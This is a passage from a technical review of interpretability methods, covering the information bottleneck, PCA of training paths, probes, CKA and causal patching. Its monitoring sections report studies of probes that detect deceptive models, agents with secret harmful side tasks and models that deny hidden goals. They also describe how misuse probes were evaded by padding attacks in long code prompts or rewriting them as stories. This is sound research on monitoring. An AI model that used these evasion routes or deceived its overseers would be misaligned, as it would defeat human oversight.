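Clustering didn't explain good generalization either. Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept most units from saturating. Compression nearly disappeared, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the unpenalized network, the loss on new inputs began to rise after about 3,200 passes, while two layers were still compressing. This is one comparison on a toy problem, but it goes against the claim that compression prevents overfitting.

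Goldfeld and colleagues also showed that clustering can have causes other than saturation. Compression occurred in a linear version of the 2017 network and in a tiny network of leaky ReLU units, which pass on a fraction of each negative sum and never saturate.

In wide layers, binning has the opposite fault and can miss real clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit in a digit classifier only two bins, but a layer of 128 units still has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, and nearly every one of 10,000 images produced a different pattern. The binned information therefore stayed close to its maximum throughout training, although the distances between activations showed that the later layers had separated the classes.

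### The bottleneck in 2025 and 2026

Tishby's group continued to develop the theory after the critique. The first author's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes a 2019 manuscript on compression and generalization. Results from other groups still conflict. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites Gabrié and colleagues, who found that ReLU networks can compress if the task contains irrelevant information, and a 2023 analysis that reported both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistency to the estimators, whose results depend heavily on their settings and can be badly wrong with realistic amounts of data.

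*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that ReLU networks generalize well without a compression phase. It proposes a different measure that shows clear compression in many cases where the original doesn't. This compression would support the theory only if the new measure also predicted something independent, such as which networks will do well on new data. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the idea to language models by treating their training as lossy compression, and acknowledges the earlier criticisms.

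The bottleneck is more secure as a training objective. Saxe and colleagues had suggested this use for networks with built-in noise, where the information is finite. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies it to models that first predict human-readable concepts and then base their answers on them. An extra loss term encourages the concept layer to drop unnecessary details of the input. Developers can test such a term by training with and without it, and its value doesn't depend on whether ordinary networks compress by themselves.

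### Random walks that resemble training

During training, a network's weights trace a path through a space with one dimension per weight. Researchers often apply principal component analysis to the points along this path and plot the first few components. The first two components usually account for most of the variance and the plot is a smooth curve, so training looks simple and orderly.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what the method returns for a random walk, where each step goes in a new random direction. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

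6 / (π²k²).

The first three components hold 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8% of the walk's variance, or 83% in total, even though the walk has no preferred direction. After t of n steps, the walk's position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n).

Every such walk gives nearly the same plot because random steps in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. These distances determine the plot, except for reflections.

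Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1. The curve turns around halfway through the walk, although nothing about the walk changes there. Other pairs of components give looping figures called Lissajous curves.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, yet the trained network assigned 71% of new images to the correct category out of 1,000. The plots are accurate projections of the path, but their smoothness isn't evidence of orderly learning. The main difference from a random walk was a larger first component, which suggests a steady drift in one direction.

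Even a slight drift changes these plots a lot, because displacement from drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random displacement grows only with the square root of that number. Over 1,000 steps, a drift of 4.5% of the typical step length contributes as much variance as all the random motion, which raises the first component's share of the variance from 61% to about 80%.

The weights of a linear classifier behaved more like a random walk in a bowl, where every step also pulls them slightly back towards the bottom. In many dimensions, such a walk never settles at the bottom. If each step pulls it back by 1% of its distance from the bottom, it ends up wandering about seven step lengths away.

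Papers still cite high percentages as evidence. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) trained a small network with two objectives for solving differential equations. The first two components held 95% of the variance of the optimizer's path with one objective and 92% with the other, and the paper concluded that the plot gives a great deal of insight into that path. Both figures exceed the random walk's 76%, but a walk with enough drift would also reach them.

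### Controls for smooth curves and waves

The sentiment study could compare trained networks with untrained ones, but an untrained network has no training path. A random walk with matching step sizes is a better baseline. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text for language models, built such a walk for each optimization path by shuffling the lengths of the actual steps and giving each step a random direction. It then counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the walk's variance.

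For a model with 135 million parameters, the real paths needed 13.1 components on average and the random ones 14.7, so any running sum of steps would produce most of the apparent simplicity. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the real paths needed 82.8 components and the random ones 51.3. The larger model's paths did have structure that the random ones lacked, but that structure made them more complicated.

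A turning point in a plot of principal components needs support from evidence outside the plot. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the outputs of transformers at successive stages of training. It warns that turning points in such plots can come from the cosine pattern, and it treats its own trend as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar kinds of input showed a matching one.

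The same waves appear in other sciences. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's discovery of "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience data analysis. Signals that change smoothly over time or space, and brief signals that occur at slightly different times, produce wave-shaped principal components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording add that jPCA, a related method for finding rotations in brain activity, can detect ones that don't exist. In genetics, *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* derives wave-shaped components and a horseshoe-shaped plot from a mathematical model, and finds similar components in simulated and real measurements of gene activity in single cells.

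In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the slowest waves hold the most variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) used this pattern to check a network that had learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components of the network's vectors for the number of protons separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness alone can't explain this split, because it would have put slow waves in those components, and switching between even and odd is the fastest alternation that whole numbers allow. However, regularities in the training data can also produce waves.

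## Decoding and comparing representations, from 2016

Mutual information measures how much a layer's activations reveal about the input, but not how hard that information is to extract. Two methods from brain imaging come closer to measuring that difficulty. In pattern decoding, researchers train a classifier to identify what a person was looking at, such as a face or a house, from the activity of many voxels. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they measure how much the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli differ and put the results in a table. They can then compare the tables of two people, or of a brain and a neural network, without matching individual voxels or units. Hu and colleagues cite Haxby's work from 2001 and Kriegeskorte's from 2008 as part of neuroscience's shift from studying single neurons to studying whole populations of them.

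### Linear probes

The linear probe is the machine-learning counterpart of pattern decoding. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, arrived at it from a puzzle in information theory. No layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it, yet deeper layers are more useful for classification. They compare this to a photograph of a lion and the same photograph printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone standing near the lion.

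To probe a layer, researchers freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it and record the layer's activations h. They then fit a classifier,

p = softmax(W h + b),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities, and test it on new inputs. Fitting changes only W and b, so the probe leaves the network as it was. Alain and Bengio liken a set of probes to thermometers placed at different points.

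In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of new images. The error rate was 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It fell at almost every step, although training does not directly require the middle layers to make the categories easy to separate.

Such a decline can also occur without learning. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it, the error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites later studies that recovered information about language from random embeddings with high accuracy. Results from these probes, too, need to be compared with results from random networks.

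### What the probe can memorize

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of revealing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. If "dog" happened to draw the label for verbs, then every "dog" counted as a verb. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so the probe has to memorize the label of each word. They defined

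selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units predicts arbitrary labels almost as well, so its accuracy on parts of speech is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

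Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps the probe predict parts of speech because many words nearly always have the same one.

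By that explanation, accuracy on random labels depends partly on how easily the probe can recognize each word from the activations, so the control does not isolate the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to communicate the labels with the help of the activations. A probe that has to memorize needs a longer description, so this measure penalizes complexity without a separate control task.

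In some cases the control rules out memorization. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small networks that track the state of a sequence, such as whether it has contained an odd or even number of ones. The probes reached only baseline accuracy when labels were shuffled between sequences, but nearly 100% with the real labels, except for one combination of task and network, where they reached 94%.

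### Present, used, or useful to a monitor

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in a layer, not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer consists of two numbers, one for an object's shape and one for its colour, and the network's answer depends only on the shape. A probe can decode the colour perfectly, but setting the colour number to zero does not change the network's answer.

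Trained language models also contain information they may not use. Hu and colleagues cite Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. They also cite Elazar and colleagues (2021), who introduced *amnesic probing*, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether behaviour changes. Removing a property that a probe detects easily may have little effect on behaviour, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to the property's importance.

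Removal can also mislead in the other direction, because a layer may hold a second copy of the property, as with redundant units. Unchanged behaviour therefore does not show that the network can do without the property. Training a new probe after the deletion would reveal the surviving copy. The full title of *Refit the Probe* states that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity.

A third claim is that a probe can serve as a monitor, warning people about what the model is doing or being asked to do. A monitor must be accurate on the inputs it will receive in use, raise few enough false alarms and run at an acceptable cost. A probe can pass the strictest control task and still fail all three requirements. Monitoring does not require the probed direction to play a causal role, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though smoke does not cause fires. Nor does it require a correct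 theory of the model.

### Monitors for misuse

The clearest advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 probe by McKenzie and colleagues that detects high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. The probe rivalled fine-tuned language models with as little as a millionth of the computation.

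In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes only on short prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks, but 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code.

Averaging explains the failure. Suppose a 50-token attack scores 2 per token, harmless text scores −1 per token, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. The attack would raise an alarm on its own, but adding 9,950 harmless tokens lowers the average to (50 × 2 − 9,950)/10,000 = −0.985. Using the highest token score instead of the average catches the attack, but longer harmless prompts are more likely to contain a token that scores above 0 by accident. One probe that used the highest score caught all the long attacks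 but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, a probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. Its overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Having Flash check only the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was unsure appeared to work better than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. But when another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash 20.65%. These results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

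Anthropic also uses a linear probe as the first stage of a larger system, described by Cunningham and colleagues. The probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, whose score is averaged with the probe's. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of a similar one without a probe. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, nobody found a method that worked on all eight test questions.

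This is good evidence for combining the probe with a classifier, but weaker evidence for using the probe alone, which flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. The combination worked well partly because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

### Monitors for deception

Deception is harder to label than a request for malware, and probes for it have transferred less reliably. A common method, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research in 2025, puts the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive, then trains a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that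 a random deceptive example gets a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The average was 0.689. On questions where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the score was 0.374, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive. But probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. So the activations separated lies from honest answers within individual collections, but one direction did not work for all of them. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing the best wording for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but that choice required knowing the results.

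In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a more powerful probe, a small transformer that reads several layers, on much broader data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They tested it on agents secretly instructed to pursue a harmful side task. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compared the probe's scores for the two. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

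Their most striking test used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both denied having a goal that only one of them had, so only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so a monitor that saw only the text would have had little evidence to distinguish the lies from the honest denials. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Earlier work had found probes ineffective in this setting.

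A probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of falsification cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. If one case in 1,000 involved falsification, the probe at the 2% rate would raise about 57 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones in 100,000 cases.

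The *AgentDecept* probe also did not read the activations of the model that misbehaved. Gemini produced the actions, and the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a record of those actions. The probe must therefore have relied on evidence in the record.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much a model's original activations improve monitoring. They gave models a nudge, such as a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output, and trained monitors to predict whether the nudge had changed the answer. Some monitors had the activations from the original run, while others had only the activations the same model produced when it processed a paraphrase, a transcript pasted into one message, or a replay under a new system prompt. Having the original activations helped consistently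 but raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. It helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour.

This is compatible with the hidden-goal result. A replay through the same model still depends on what training put into its weights, and the two models that made the same denial had different weights. Activations should add the most information when the text alone doesn't determine the answer. In many other cases, a probe is mainly a way to use the model's processing of the text that takes little compute.

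### Comparing whole layers

A probe needs a label to predict. Similarity indices instead compare two layers as a whole, as RSA does. A popular one is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Put one network's activations in a table X, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the other network, with the same inputs in the same order, to get Y. Linear CKA is

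CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. XᵀY has one entry for each pair of units, one from each network, and the entry is large if the two units rise and fall together. CKA equals 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similar each input is to each other input, give the same score, so CKA is a close relative of RSA.

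Two unrelated networks should score 0, but they don't. Suppose all the activations are independent random numbers with variance 1, and each network has d units. XᵀY has d² entries, each a sum of n random products, so the numerator is about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n, while the other entries, roughly d² of them, have squares that average n. So ‖XᵀX‖² is about n²d + nd², or nd(n + d), and the same holds for Y. The score is therefore about

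nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, the expected CKA score is 0.11 for networks with 128 units, 0.50 for 1,024 units and 0.80 for 4,096. Raising the number of inputs to 10,240 lowers the score for 1,024 units to 0.09. Having more units or fewer inputs therefore raises the score even when the networks have no real similarity. When units far outnumber inputs, the activations for different inputs are nearly perpendicular. Each input is then similar only to itself in both networks, and CKA counts this as agreement. The units of real networks are correlated, so they behave like fewer independent units and the effect is smaller at a given width.

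In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify this problem and another caused by model depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

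### Do large models converge?

Both problems affect the evidence for a prominent claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues reported that larger vision and language models represented matching images and captions more similarly. But larger models are also wider and deeper, which could itself raise the measured similarity.

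Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and captions and 204 pairs of models. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled which caption went with which image, searched all the pairs of layers again and recorded the highest score. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

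calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

With a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase with model size. Most of the apparent convergence in CKA was therefore an artifact of width and depth.

Another measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many of them the models share. Chance overlap is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width of the models. The measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. More capable models were increasingly similar in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

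Shuffling tests whether the match between images and captions matters, but it doesn't show why the models agree. Two untrained networks given the same photographs could also pass, because their activations both depend on the same pixels. Shared input is a less plausible explanation for images and captions, which have a subject in common but no pixels or words. Still, agreement about neighbours is much weaker than a shared model of reality. The language models and most of the vision models predate 2025, so whether the trend holds in current models is an open question.

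*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The researchers linked all 1,024 items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item, and counted the links that each pair of models shared. All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. But the tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. It is therefore partly a local measure, which helps explain why its results correlated at 0.968 with those for shared neighbours.

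You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to about 39%, the score for agreement on neighbours fell to 39% of its original value and the score for agreement on the tree fell to 35%. Any such penalty lowers the scores, so the drop alone proves little. It is more telling that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the penalty became stricter.

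## Interventions from causal inference, from 2020

Probes and similarity indices describe the activations a network produces when it runs normally. Causal inference, which epidemiologists and economists use to separate causes from correlations, is the study of what would happen if someone intervened. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the change affect everything downstream.

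Neural networks looked ideal for causal inference because researchers know every connection, can set any unit and can rerun the same input. Epidemiologists, by contrast, rarely know all the causes of a disease, can't set most of them at will, and never see the same patient both with and without a drug. Researchers studying networks avoid the usual trouble with unobserved variables, but they have to find a few meaningful variables among millions of numbers. Most of the later disputes have been about that problem.

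### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. Mediation analysis measures the two effects separately.

Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, the mediator is m = 2x, and the output is y = x + 3m. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 7, which is the total effect. Changing x to 1 but holding m at its old value of 0 raises y from 0 to 1, which is the direct effect. Leaving x at 0 but setting m to 2, the value it would have if x were 1, raises y from 0 to 6, which is the indirect effect.

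Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they don't always. If y = x + 3m + xm, the direct effect is still 1 and the indirect effect is still 6, but the total is 9. The extra 2 comes from the xm term, which contributes only when x and m change together.

In a network, x is the input text and m can be a unit, an attention head or a whole layer. Researchers measure an indirect effect by running the network on one input while giving m the activation it had on another, a technique called activation patching.

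### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability that the next word was "he" by the probability that it was "she". The ratio was 0.14 with "nurse" and 13.1 with "man" in its place. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find which parts of the model carried the effect, they ran the "nurse" sentence but replaced selected activations with those from the "man" sentence.

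The bias came from training. The average total effect on sentences about professions was 112 in the smallest standard GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same architecture with random weights. In a separate test on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, patching ten of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them. In the random network, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

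Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect while others increased it, which is partly why the best ten could match the total. The heads seemed to act fairly independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear.

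### Interchange interventions

An indirect effect measures how much a component matters but not what it computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to test hypotheses about what components compute. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, guess which part of the network holds each of its variables, and check whether corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network produce the same output.

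Take a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with those from (4, 5, 6). If L holds x + y, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score a hypothesis by its *interchange-intervention accuracy*:

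IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested).

If the two agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory and uses IIA to measure how close the algorithm comes to being one when agreement is imperfect.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a hard reasoning task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every", "some" and "no". A version of BERT trained on the task got 88% of new examples right, while a recurrent network got 46%. The candidate algorithm compared matching phrases in the two sentences and combined the results step by step. From 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, the researchers looked for the largest subset in which every swap gave the predicted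 result. These subsets were much larger for BERT than for the recurrent network, but they were still only part of the data, so the evidence that BERT used the algorithm is limited to those examples.

Interchange interventions were also more selective than probes. Probes could read the relation between two phrases from nearly every location tested, but swapping activations had the predicted effect at only a few.

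### Tracing and editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for the place where a model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, needs three runs. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" usually spoils the answer. The last run has the same noise, but one activation is restored to its clean value. The indirect effect of that activation is

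IE = P(Seattle, one activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted).

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feedforward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention layers recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject.

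They then used this picture to change facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in a feedforward layer as a lookup table that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value Wk. To replace that value with v, it adds a correction to the matrix. In the simplest case the new matrix is

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v, and any key at right angles to k still returns its old value. (ROME itself also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to protect other keys.) ROME made the model give the new answer for 99.8% of the facts in a standard test, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

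In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit at a given layer works best for the facts that tracing locates there, as it should if tracing finds where facts are stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

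One reason is that edit success varied little between layers. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This also undermines the original confirmation, because an edit that works at almost any layer can't show that the fact was stored in the layer edited. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance in edit success.

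Both measurements were valid, since tracing finds activations that carry information about a fact and editing finds weights that can override the answer. The false confidence came from treating success at one as proof of the other. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also questions whether the edits change knowledge at all. ROME reliably changed the sentence it targeted but did much worse when the test used a synonym or reversed the relation. The paper concludes that the edits alter associations between particular words.

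### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases. A simple algorithm could do this task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other.

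Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, which replaces a component's activation only along chosen routes through the model. This separates heads that affect the output directly from heads that act through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so the patch removed information about which name was which and kept the grammar.

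Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this signal to steer the attention of "name mover" heads away from "John", so the name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

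Some heads did not fit the simple algorithm. Two made the right answer less likely, possibly because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Backup name movers took over when the researchers removed the regular ones, a case of self-repair. The circuit also leaves out what the feedforward layers do. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing them all destroyed the behaviour.

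Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit. It should perform the task as well as the whole model, include every component the model uses for the task, and include no irrelevant ones. Their circuit did much better than a simpler one that could also perform the task, but it failed the hardest tests. Researchers have since used the task as a standard test case, including to show what can go wrong.

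### Several algorithms for one network

More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on interchange interventions. In the network that adds x, y and z, the layer under study might merely keep the three numbers in separate units, which the output then adds up. Swapping the first two units gives 4 + 5 + 3, as the hypothesis "x + y first" predicts. Swapping the last two gives 1 + 5 + 6, as "y + z first" predicts, and "x + z first" passes in the same way. All three hypotheses reach an IIA of 100%, although the layer hasn't added anything yet. The test establishes only that each pair of units affects the output through its sum.

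In this case, swapping one unit at a time would reveal the three separate numbers, but larger networks offer many more possibilities. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for networks with random weights. The problem affects both of the usual approaches. Researchers who find a circuit and then interpret it can find several algorithms that fit, and those who start from an algorithm and look for it in the network can find several circuits that match.

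*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. The first is data too weak for researchers to choose between explanations, and restricting which explanations they consider can help. The second is a network that contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, like the two units that copied the same input in the earlier example. Only more targeted interventions can separate these mechanisms.

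### Dormant pathways

Single units are often the wrong variables, so researchers also patch directions in activation space. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a rotation of its activations so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect an algorithm predicts.

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a direction found this way can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. For example, a layer might contain two numbers, a and b. The number a is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but it doesn't affect later layers. Changing b would affect them, but b is 0 for every input. Patching either number alone with its value from another input therefore doesn't change the network's output.

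Patching along the diagonal takes a + b from the other input and keeps a − b from the original. The original activation is (−1, 0) and the other is (1, 0), so the patched activation has a sum of 1 and a difference of −1, which makes it (0, 1). The patch has turned variation in a, which does not affect the output, into a value of b that never occurs naturally, and this changes the output. An experimenter could easily conclude that the diagonal carries the variable, even if the network transmits it somewhere else.

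In 2024, Wu and colleagues published a reply disputing the argument that such results are illusions. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both papers. Stating the claim precisely can settle some of the disagreement. In the toy example, moving the activations along the diagonal changes the output, but the network doesn't ordinarily use the diagonal to produce it.

The dormant pathway is one case of a wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, showed that interventions often create activations the network would never produce. If the network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They proved that some swap of coordinates will leave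 the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes. They also found such departures in real models, with DAS and two other common kinds of intervention.

Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it wasn't harmless in a toy network that Grant and colleagues built. A score above 0 meant class A, and the network had two kinds of class B input, both of which scored 0. Adding the average difference in activations between the classes moved both kinds into class A, so the intervention appeared to succeed completely. But for one kind, the whole score came from a unit that was inactive on every natural input.

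Their partial remedy adds a penalty while DAS learns its rotation, to keep patched activations close to natural ones with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely, but even a small departure from natural activations can still activate one.

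### Maps that can fit anything

DAS normally allows only rotations and similar linear maps between activations and variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and some features may not be stored linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task.

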